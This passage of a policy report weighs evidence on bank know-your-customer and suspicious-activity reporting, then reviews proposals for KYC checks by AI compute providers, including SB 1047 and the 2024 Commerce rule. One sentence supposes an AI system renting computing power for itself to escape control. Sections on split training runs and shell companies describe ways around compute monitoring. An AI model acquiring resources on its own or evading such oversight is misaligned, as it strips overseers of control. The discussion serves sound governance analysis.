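Banks ignored or refused the customer more often when the customer posed the terrorism risk. Otherwise they treated risky and harmless companies much the same, both in offering accounts and in asking who owned the company. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so any representative could have supplied it. The company's stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million a year, also made no difference to how banks responded.

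The banks did not favour the rich companies, as greedy banks would have, or question the risky ones more, as cautious banks would have. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version of the study, suggests that banks may follow routines that respond to neither risk nor reward. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar complaint in 2019, describing a "tick-box process" and a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks.

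However, the bank experiment recorded only answers to a first email, and a bank may ask harder questions before it opens the account. The experiment also did not measure how well banks monitor accounts afterwards.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American arm of one of Canada's largest banks, shows what can go wrong at that later stage. It had the formal parts of an anti-money-laundering programme, including compliance staff, written procedures and monitoring software, but in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN.

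According to the Justice Department, about 92 percent of the bank's transactions by volume, worth some $18.3 trillion, went through without automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. The monitoring system left out whole types of payment. The bank knew of weaknesses but had told its managers to keep budgets, including compliance budgets, flat from year to year while the business grew.

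Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One of them deposited large amounts of cash at branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank filed the required reports on much of this cash, but hundreds of them did not name the man who brought it in, so an examiner who only counted the reports would have missed the omission.

Better identification at account opening would not have prevented most of this. The failure was in monitoring the accounts, and it resulted from a decision about money. Nazzari and Reuter see a general conflict of interest, because governments make banks police customers whose business is often profitable. Regulators have fined virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe for laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which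 summarises their review. The fines do not seem to worry shareholders, since if they affect a bank's share price at all, they raise it.

### What investigators do with the reports

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Ten big institutions filed about 45 percent of the SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

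No agency could investigate 13,000 new suspicions a day. The clearest evidence of how the reports are used comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, FinCEN's database held at least one report on the main subject. But only 11.7 percent of their cases began with a report, and nine in ten of those began with a SAR. Much more often, the investigators already had a suspect and could look up what banks had reported.

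The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of the system, uses the same figures as evidence of failure. It attributes the whole 11.7 percent to SARs, although FinCEN's figure covers every kind of report. Cato also estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025. On that estimate, SARs started roughly 275 cases, or about one for every 17,000 filed. This is a harsh way to count, because the IRS is only one of 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool, and a report that starts no case may still help with one. Even so, it indicates how rarely a single report starts an investigation.

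The 88.6 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because a report on a suspect may have been decisive or may have added nothing to what investigators knew. Someone who runs a cash business will generate cash reports whether or not they commit a crime. FinCEN also links reports to 47.6 percent of the FBI's active organised drug crime investigations, 38.8 percent of its complex financial crime cases and 15.1 percent of its international terrorism cases, but these percentages do not show what the reports contributed either.

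Banks have tried to measure the usefulness of SARs themselves. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had together filed more than 640,000 SARs the year before. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of them. The institute was campaigning for lighter rules, and its figure understates how often SARs are used, because investigators can read them in the database without contacting the bank. The survey does show that most banks hear little about the reports they file.

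Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) adds that the Justice Department was falling short of a legal duty to supply such information. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (February 2024) still called for better information on whether federal efforts work, and financial institutions told its auditors they wanted more updates on current threats and more advice on writing good reports.

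About 1,400 people who search FinCEN's database answered its 2025 survey, and 86 percent of them said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether those who answered were typical. People who find the database useful are probably more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Where the records help

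The case for the system is much stronger once investigators have a name. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, they can ask FinCEN to send the names of suspected money launderers or terrorists to financial institutions across the country, which search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each name. These searches work only because banks have recorded who their customers are, and they would find very little if customers could open accounts under any name they liked.

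Authorities can also stop a traceable payment if they hear about it in time. FinCEN runs a Rapid Response Program for victims of online fraud, such as a company that has paid a fake invoice. It quickly passes details to its counterparts in other countries, which may be able to freeze the money before the thieves move it. Victims reported $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal 2025. Foreign partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to the victims. The 50 percent is not comparable with the 0.2 percent for laundered money in general, because it covers only cases in which someone noticed the theft and reported it.

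Investigators also search SARs without waiting for a suspect. The IRS leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts. The teams meet regularly to find promising reports and assign them to an agency. They seized assets worth $385.4 million from fiscal 2023 through 2025, or about $27 for each of the more than 14 million SARs from those years. But that figure excludes prison sentences, money that other agencies recovered, and cases that the reports only made easier to prove.

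Bank records seem to help solve crimes and prove them in court. The evidence that they stop criminals from using banks is much weaker.

### What the checks cost

*The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, puts worldwide compliance spending at over $200 billion in 2023. Fracassi and colleagues give a range of $200 billion to $400 billion a year, based on a consultants' study published by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has some interest in a high estimate. These totals cover more than identity checks.

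GAO examined costs at 11 American banks in 2018. Checking customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the banks' direct compliance costs on average, and reporting for another 28 percent. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but one would expect small banks to spend a larger share, because they need monitoring software and a compliance officer just as large banks do and have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

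Strict American rules appear to have moved lending from smaller banks to larger ones, according to research by Agca, Slutzky and Zeume cited by Fracassi and colleagues. Another study that Fracassi and colleagues cite found that tougher enforcement in Colombia reduced criminals' deposits, and that the banks then lent less to businesses with no connection to crime.

### Reporting too much

The law protects a bank that files an unnecessary SAR but not a bank that fails to file a necessary one, so many banks may report whenever they have any doubt. This habit, known as defensive reporting, benefits the bank but gives investigators more useless reports to search through.

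It is hard to say how many of the 4.8 million SARs are defensive. The low follow-up rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey could mean that many are, but it could also mean that overworked police ignore good reports. A rising number of reports does not prove that banks are becoming more nervous, either. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied banks that received new deposits from the American shale gas boom, and found that those that gained more filed fewer SARs in unrelated states. Their explanation is that a bank short of deposits relaxes its standards, attracts more criminals, and then has more to report. They also found that banks with many reports were more likely to commit violations later.

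A regulator cannot judge a bank by the number of reports it files, because a large number may come from a careful bank, a frightened one, or one with many criminal customers.

Over-reporting is easier to see in the automatic reports on large cash transactions. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in the ten years to fiscal 2023. In December 2024 GAO advised FinCEN to reduce the number of unused reports, for example by adjusting the $10,000 threshold, and to drop fields that institutions rarely fill in. GAO concluded that these changes could save work without making the reports less useful to law enforcement.

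### Dropping risky customers

A bank can avoid closer checks on risky customers by refusing them. De-risking means refusing or dropping whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them. It may harm charities that work in war zones, money transfer firms, or small banks in poor countries that need an account at an American bank to make dollar payments.

The bank account experiment found something similar in individual decisions. When customers carried a risk of secrecy or terrorism, banks tended to accept or reject them outright instead of asking for more documents. Such a rejection may keep out a criminal, but it would also have kept out an honest company from Pakistan.

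Studies of whole economies measure wider effects but cannot easily separate de-risking from other compliance costs. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's cross-border trade fell by an average of 3.7 percent in the four years after a FATF evaluation, relative to similar countries. Most of the decline came in the third and fourth years, when trade was about 10 percent below its earlier level. The decline was smaller when the country's rules became more like those of its trading partners. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. The researchers suggest that investors making large, long-term commitments value a cleaner financial system, while traders have to get many separate payments through a bank's checks.

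De-risking probably hurts poor countries most. Nazzari and Reuter find that financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain low-income countries to reduce their own risk. Their example is South Sudan, which has trouble obtaining international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations. De-risking can also work against the purpose of the rules, because a customer who loses a bank account may turn to cash or to a less careful bank, which leaves investigators with fewer records to search.

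### What another KYC regime could learn from banks

Any government that extends KYC rules to a new industry should expect many businesses to collect documents without thinking much about risk. It could detect this by sending in fake customers, but not by reading the businesses' written procedures. Such tests are cheap enough that three academics ran them across most of the world. Their shell company experiments suggest that licensing and inspection make more difference than the wording of the rule.

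If the new rules include reports to the government, someone has to read them and tell the businesses which ones were useful. That is easier to arrange at the start than after millions of reports. The government would also have to record how often investigators use the reports and what results. American agencies still mostly fail to do this for reports from banks.

Banks' records have been most useful after a crime, when investigators had a name and time to search. Customer checks for AI could reasonably be expected to help catch offenders in a similar way. There is less reason to expect them to prevent a single disastrous act, because prevention is the use of bank checks with the least evidence behind it.

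## Proposals for checks by providers of computing power

Bank regulators supervise thousands of institutions with a vast number of accounts, most of them harmless. In 2023, researchers proposed similar checks for AI and hoped the job would be much smaller. The largest training runs needed tens of thousands of chips, few companies could rent out that many, and few customers could pay for them. A rule for compute providers would therefore affect a handful of businesses, and each would need to examine only a few customers closely.

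Providers already had much of what they needed to carry out checks, since they meter use to bill customers and can stop a customer's work at any time. But the argument for relying on providers holds only while developers rent their chips and dangerous models remain expensive to train.

Several organisations called early for know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers. Microsoft, itself a compute provider, did so in May 2023, as Egan and Heim note. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, addressed to the White House science office, recommended KYC for compute purchases "above some very large size". In July the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) asked for KYC-style checks on heavy users and government tracking of data centres that could train the most advanced models. These proposals were not independent of one another,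 since Heim worked at GovAI and Tim Fist of CNAS later wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* with him and Egan. OpenAI also wrote to the government that summer, but its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) started from the safety practices it applied to its own services.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed requiring full checks only for customers whose use of computing power reached a threshold. They suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer near the threshold could presumably afford the cost of the checks. American and foreign customers would face the same checks.

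The provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the start-up in the first section, which rents computing power for up to 10²⁵ operations, would set off the first warning at the end of its rental. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

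The total computing power a customer uses is a rough guide to the size of a training run. Developers also run experiments, so they may use two to four times as much as the final run needs. Checks based on this total would therefore tend to cover too many customers rather than too few. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers used either far less than the threshold or far more. Chips were so scarce in 2023 that anyone who wanted thousands of them had to negotiate with a sales team, which gave the provider a chance to run its checks in advance.

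A corporate customer would supply its name, address, proof of incorporation and tax number, much as it would to a bank. It would also list its directors, senior managers and board members. The provider would collect the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and beneficial owners, and check the answers against official registers. The customer would explain in general terms what the computing power was for. If it planned to rent some of it to others, the provider would check them too.

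Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN, including the 25 percent ownership threshold, so their scheme would have the same gap as the bank rules. They hoped that FinCEN's new ownership database would make shell companies less useful for hiding a customer's identity. FinCEN exempted American companies from the database in 2025, so a compute provider could no longer expect it to help with customers incorporated in the United States.

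After the initial checks, the provider would watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. A customer might say that it was running a finished model, for example, while its chips behaved as if they were training a new one. The provider would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include:

- a place on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions;
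- owners, directors, internet addresses or large data transfers that link the customer to a country of concern;
- money from an unclear source;
- a request for much more computing power than the leading models need.

Unlike a bank, which reports a customer because something looks suspicious, a compute provider would sometimes report one simply because its project was ambitious. A report would therefore not necessarily suggest wrongdoing. Reporting ambitious projects makes sense if the government wants early warning of a jump in AI capabilities, which was one of Egan and Heim's aims.

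A new AI policy unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with help from the export control bureau, FinCEN and the Defense Department. The unit would regularly review the threshold with industry. It could lower the threshold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, or raise the threshold if society became better at coping with such models. Providers would keep records of the computing power they granted or refused, but Egan and Heim did not propose a retention period.

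Regulators hardly enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, and few banks complied. That year a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines for deliberate violations from the start, and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. The government could also order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer who broke the rules.

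One possible benefit of identity checks has no equivalent in banking. Egan and Heim suggest that the checks could help stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself, since it would not be a legitimate legal entity. The system would presumably have to find a person or company willing to rent it on the system's behalf.

### Why not simply ban more sales?

A July 2023 bill in Congress would have banned remote use of export-controlled chips by customers in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a ban, arguing that Chinese companies would build their own capacity or rent elsewhere, while American companies would lose business and the government could no longer see what the customers were doing. They also argued that renting a few chips gave China no strategic advantage. They would instead require a licence when a company on the Entity List wanted computing power above the threshold.

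Whether to rent computing power to a rival depends on how much one values information about the rival compared with denying it resources. A provider can switch off a rented chip, but this helps only until the training run ends, because the customer can then download the model's weights and keep them even if its account is closed. A provider that takes two months to become suspicious of a two-month training run has lost most of its advantage over a chip seller.

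The government has since focused much of its effort on the chips themselves, most recently with the November 2026 licence rule that Morrison Foerster describe.

### Record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Egan and Heim focused mostly on identifying who was renting the chips. Five months later, they and six co-authors described a broader set of four roles for providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing rules by restricting access.

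Record keeping is the easiest of the proposed checks, because providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. If a model caused harm, the records could show who trained it, as bank records help investigators who already have a suspect.

Verifying what a customer says about its computing use is harder. Suppose a developer must notify the government before a training run above a certain size, and it tells its provider that it is training ten small models rather than one large one. The provider can check how many chips are working together, how data moves between them and how much power they draw. A large training run tends to keep many chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Six compute providers told the researchers in interviews that companies like theirs often already collected this kind of data to improve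 their services.

Software can sort such patterns quite well in the laboratory. Using data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, researchers trained a program that distinguished between ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to the government. If a provider ran 1,000 harmless jobs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, it would have 50 false alarms to investigate, which could easily exceed the number of very large training runs in the country.

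A provider also cannot tell whether a developer used genetic data or carried out a required safety test unless it looks at the developer's code and data. It can estimate how big a training run is, but it is much less likely to find out whether the resulting model will be dangerous.

Providers already suspend accounts, so enforcement is technically simple. A provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or reduce a customer's computing power during an investigation. The difficulty in 2024 was legal. The government's proposed powers to block cloud customers covered foreigners who used American servers for hacking, but not American developers. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

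### The versions in Congress and California

Two groups of legislators took up the idea in 2024. In April, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework to prevent AI from helping people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their letter to colleagues (U.S. Senate, 2024) cites testimony by Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND at a September 2023 hearing. Senators heard at that hearing that the government might lack the authority to deal with such risks.

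The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill better known as SB 1047, was much more detailed. It mainly regulated developers, but one clause covered companies that operate large computing clusters. The clause did not use the term KYC, though a committee analysis for the California Assembly did.

| Proposal | Trigger | Customer data | Retention | Power to shut down |
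|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, October 2023 | Total use at about the level needed to train GPT-4 | Company documents, directors, beneficial owners, purpose | No period given | Government can order a provider to pause or stop service |
| U.S. Senate framework, April 2024 | Large purchases or rentals, possibly at the levels in Executive Order 14110 | No list, but sellers and providers must know and vet customers | No period given | None for computing power |
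| California Legislature, SB 1047, August 2024 | Enough computing power to train a model with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or to adapt one at a lower limit | Identity, source of payment, email, telephone, purpose, internet addresses and access times | Seven years | Provider must be able to shut down a customer's training and models promptly |

The senators' framework covered companies that sell chips as well as those that rent them out, so a developer could not avoid it by buying its own chips. The framework's main control came later, when a developer would need a licence to release its model. The senators had not decided who should run the system, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments.

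In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill based on the framework. Its KYC standards would have applied only to foreign customers, but with no minimum amount of computing power. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have collected each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, and the place where the product would be used. A new office in the Commerce Department would have set the rules for keeping these records. The senators introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing.

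SB 1047 treated American and foreign customers alike and required providers to keep records for seven years, two years longer than banks generally must. In other respects it was weaker than the bank rules. A provider did not have to ask who owned a corporate customer, and it could collect the company's contact details instead of information about any individual. A front company with a working telephone and a valid means of payment could probably have passed these checks. The provider had to validate the information only if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power. The provider had no duty to report suspicions, although the state's attorney general could request its records.

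The fines were small too, compared with the more than $100 million a provider might be earning from a customer it had failed to check. A provider that broke the customer rules faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to $10 million for related violations. The bill required providers to be able to shut down a customer's models, but the clause did not specify when they should do so or who could order it.

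California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous.

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a much lower limit, under which cloud companies and data centres would need a licence, with KYC duties, if they had more than 10¹⁷ operations a second of computing capacity. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 100 chips, compared with about 100,000 for a cluster under SB 1047. Customers would find it harder to avoid such a rule by using small providers, but it would no longer cover only a handful of companies.

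Interest in Congress has since turned to foreign customers. A draft bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer prepared in January 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and notify intelligence agencies if they found links to specified foreign entities. The bill's title refers to training AI models, but the Commerce Department could block such a customer only for malicious cyber activity.

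### Developers with their own data centres

Some of the largest AI developers, such as Google and Meta, have their own data centres. Others had close partnerships with their computing providers in 2024, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. The small number of large providers makes regulation simpler, but it also means that many of them have a financial interest in the training runs they would check.

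Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider and developer could collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on the closest partnerships. They would also apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by saying it had no customer. SB 1047 dealt with this more simply by placing most of its duties on the developer.

An identity check is pointless for a company like Google, since everyone knows who is training the model. A regulator needs an honest account of the training run, and ordinary inspections may be a better way to get one than KYC. An unknown organisation that quietly buys enough chips to train a model itself is a harder case. It would not deal with a compute provider, so only a check at the sale of the chips could help.

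### Runs split between providers

A customer could also keep each order small, as some bank customers split up cash deposits to avoid a report. If the start-up rents 2,000 chips for 20 days from each of three providers in turn, and moves its partly trained model from one to the next, each provider sees only a third of the training run.

Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers check the speed of a cluster as well as the total work it does. Each of the three clusters is fast enough to do the whole job in 60 days. Checking speed would help, but many honest customers may also want a fast cluster for three weeks, so a provider would need some other reason to suspect this customer.

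If the start-up used all three providers at once, each cluster could be smaller and slower. Heim and colleagues respond that a threshold just above the level of existing models would make this difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few providers had clusters that large.

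The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to a developer who wants to build the world's most advanced model. One who needs only 1.5 times the threshold could split the run between two providers. Splitting a run may also have become easier. Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that large training runs needed chips in the same place. That November the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a language model with chips from 30 independent contributors on three continents. The model was small and took less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, so it does not prove that anyone could hide a very large run this way.

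Providers could catch more training runs split between them by comparing their customers. Egan and Heim worry that antitrust law might prevent this, but point out that US authorities accepted in 2014 that companies could share information about cyber threats. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they had in common without revealing the others. It would work only if the customer used the same identity with both. A developer using a different shell company with each provider would not show up as a match unless the providers had discovered who owned the companies.

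### Cheaper training

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold covers fewer important models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, almost exactly the amount that the start-up in the first section rents. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

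Egan and Heim propose lowering the threshold when necessary. That would work for a while, but each reduction would cover more customers, many of them with harmless projects, and more providers able to serve them. If the threshold fell far enough, the scheme would start to resemble bank regulation, with the costs its designers hoped to avoid.

SB 1047's cost threshold was another weakness. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law, but a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted only for general inflation. As computing power became cheaper, the same training run could have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the law, even though its risks were the same.

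Heim and colleagues argue more persuasively that new capabilities are likely to appear first in models that need a great deal of computing power. Checks on the largest runs could therefore give a government some warning, even if smaller developers could copy the results a year or two later. They accept that these checks would not control the later copies, and they also recommend other measures.

### Customer confidentiality

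The basic version of these checks uses billing records, and the more ambitious one adds measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity. Neither requires providers to inspect code or training data, which AI companies would not want. Heim and colleagues argue that the loss of privacy is modest because the customers are mostly large companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's protect people more than businesses. But the measurements can reveal something about a customer's work, and Egan and Heim would also have providers collect the home addresses of a customer's owners.

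Confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the provider, might allow closer checks without exposing secrets. In principle, the chip could prove that the customer had run a particular safety test and reveal nothing else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described this as unproven in real data centres. Confidential computing can also make a provider's checks harder, since a customer may use it to hide their work without offering any proof.

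Foreign customers also have reason to worry that the information could reach the US government. In 2022 the government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with Washington.

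Customers who still objected could rent from a provider in a country with looser rules. To discourage this, Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced American chips conditional on similar checks abroad, much as banks in countries that ignore FATF's standards risk losing access to the American financial system. They admit this could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies made the best chips.

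## The 2024 Commerce rule: verifying foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, even one renting a single cheap server, because it began as a measure against hackers rather than as AI policy. Egan and Heim's scheme and California's SB 1047 would have required checks only on the largest customers.

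The rule is based on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. President Obama had declared such an emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015. This legal basis probably explains why the order covers only foreign customers, although Americans can hack from rented servers too.

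If a provider verified each customer when the account opened, investigators would have a real name even after a hacker had moved to another server. As another reason for the checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security later said that when hackers change servers quickly, the government finds it harder to identify their victims and help them defend their networks.

The order gave Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose a rule. In September, Commerce published a list of questions instead. The Biden administration returned to the order in its 2023 national cybersecurity strategy. The strategy's implementation plan, which appears in the Cyber Policy Portal, made Commerce responsible for publishing a proposed rule. President Biden's order on AI that October added duties concerning foreign resellers and large training runs. Commerce combined all of this in one proposal, which it published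 on 29 January 2024, two and a half years late.

### Which services the rule would cover

The rule would apply to any American person or company that offers or resells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), whatever its size. It would not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because Commerce agreed with commenters who argued in 2021 that the order did not extend to such subsidiaries. A customer who signed up with an American company's Irish subsidiary might avoid the checks. But if the subsidiary was reselling its parent's service, the duties for foreign resellers could apply.

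The proposal kept the 2021 order's definition of IaaS, which requires that customers be able to run software of their choice. The definition includes free trials and covers both shared servers and servers reserved for one customer, whether or not the provider helps manage them.

Access to a finished model through an API appears to fall outside this definition. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, while the model provider decides what software runs. The customer uses a great deal of processing power but cannot install an operating system or a different model on it. On this reading, a company such as OpenAI would not have to identify the people who use its models.

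Commerce's own explanation casts some doubt on this. In the preamble to the rule, it wrote that the definition includes every service in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else controls. Read literally, that would cover online word processors and model APIs. Commerce also gave three examples of services that it thought the definition would capture:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its visitors;
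- proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic;
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server.

Like customers of a model API, customers of these services do not obviously run software of their own choice. If domain name resolution counts as IaaS, it is harder to explain why a model API does not. Commerce excluded domain name registration, reasoning that a registrar supplies no computing resources, but a model provider clearly does.

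Commenters had disagreed about the definition's scope since 2021. Many wanted Commerce to read it as broadly as possible, to catch more hackers. Others wanted a narrow reading that would exclude companies selling only software as a service (finished applications that run over the internet) or platform as a service (tools for building applications). Commerce called its definition "expansive" and asked for more comments on what it should include, but never said whether it covered model APIs.

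The narrower reading still seems better, because a court would normally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, and the text requires that the customer be able to run its own software. But some AI services are harder to classify. For example, if a model provider also let customers upload and run their own programs on its servers, that part of its business would look much more like IaaS.

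### Deciding who is foreign

A provider would first have to find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. A Russian hacker visiting Texas would count as a US person. So would a company formed in Delaware, but the rule would still cover its account if someone in Toronto owned 30 percent of it, because that owner would be foreign.

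Commerce used the same 25 percent ownership threshold as the bank rules, and also counted anyone with "substantial control" over the customer as a beneficial owner. It did not define substantial control and asked for comments on what the term should mean. Depending on the definition, a provider might have to identify either a company's chief executive alone or several senior managers.

Commerce wrote in the preamble that providers would not have to verify Americans' identities. But a foreign hacker could claim to be American, so the rule required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who made that claim. Another clause exempted an account from the rule once the provider had *verified* that the customer and its owners were all US persons.

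The proposal was also unclear about how much information Americans would have to give. According to the preamble, providers would collect the full set of details from all prospective customers, but the text of the regulation required those details only from foreign ones. Commerce asked whether this information would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans, and whether providers should have to delete what they had collected about Americans. A provider could hardly verify all its foreign customers without checking its American ones to some extent.

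### A foreign company signs up

Suppose the start-up from the first section is a Singaporean company. Two founders live in Singapore and own 40 percent each, and an investor owns the remaining 20 percent. The start-up applies for an account with an American cloud company.

The customer is foreign, so the full procedure applies. The founders are beneficial owners because of their shares, but the investor is not, unless it has substantial control in some other way. Before opening the account, the provider must obtain the following information about the company and its foreign beneficial owners:

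- names, including every name under which the company does business;
- street addresses, and the places from which they will use the service;
- the country under whose law the company exists;
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit.

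The provider would presumably collect the last item as the start-up used the service, because it cannot record visits before the account exists. Over time, the records would become a detailed log of when and where the start-up's staff worked.

The 2021 order also called for a national identification number. Commerce left this out because commenters persuaded it that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. It also did not ask for dates of birth, and without them two people with the same name could be harder to tell apart.

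Next, the provider would have to verify the answers. Like a bank, it would need only a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, and it could choose its own methods. It might look up the start-up in Singapore's company register and ask the founders for their passports, or it might rely entirely on sources other than documents. If those methods failed, it would look into the people behind the account, as a bank would.

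Suppose one founder sends an unreadable passport scan. The provider's customer identification program (CIP) must cover such cases, as a bank's does. The provider might let the start-up rent a few chips under close monitoring while the founder finds a better scan. The provider must also have a remedy for honest customers who fail the checks or have had their identities stolen.

This temporary access is hard to reconcile with another part of the rule, which required verification before the account opened. Commerce noticed the problem and asked whether it should allow any access before verification. The answer matters more for servers than for most bank accounts, because a hacker may need a server for only an afternoon and could finish an attack before the provider rejected a false passport.

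Once the account was open, the start-up would have to tell the provider about any new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate. If the start-up closed the account on 30 June 2028, the provider would have to keep the records until 30 June 2030. Commerce thought two years would give investigators enough time to request them. Two years would be too short if a victim discovered a break-in three years after the hacker closed the account. Banks generally keep such records for five years.

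### Buying through a reseller

The start-up might instead buy American cloud services from a reseller in Singapore. The American provider would then have to make sure that the reseller had its own CIP that met the same standards. If Commerce asked for a copy of the reseller's CIP, the provider would have ten days to supply it.

If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not carrying out its customer identification program, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Commerce has little power over a small reseller in Singapore, but the reseller depends on its American provider, so Commerce proposed to act through the provider.

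The reseller would not routinely have to pass the start-up's name to the American provider. Its records would be in Singapore, and American investigators would still have to get them from a foreign company. The 2021 order identified delays in getting information as a large part of the problem, and this part of the rule would not necessarily shorten them.

American resellers would have the same duties as other providers, but a company that only resold another provider's services could, by agreement, adopt that provider's CIP instead of writing its own.

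### What Commerce would receive

Each provider would have to certify to Commerce every year that its CIP complied with the rule and that it had updated the program for new services and threats. A new provider would have to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreign customer. Existing providers would probably have had a year to comply after Commerce issued a final rule.

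On the certification form, a provider would describe how it verified identities and detected hacking, state how many customers it had and which foreign countries it served, and list all its foreign resellers. It would also report how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, when it had opened each one, and when it would close it if the customer remained unverified.

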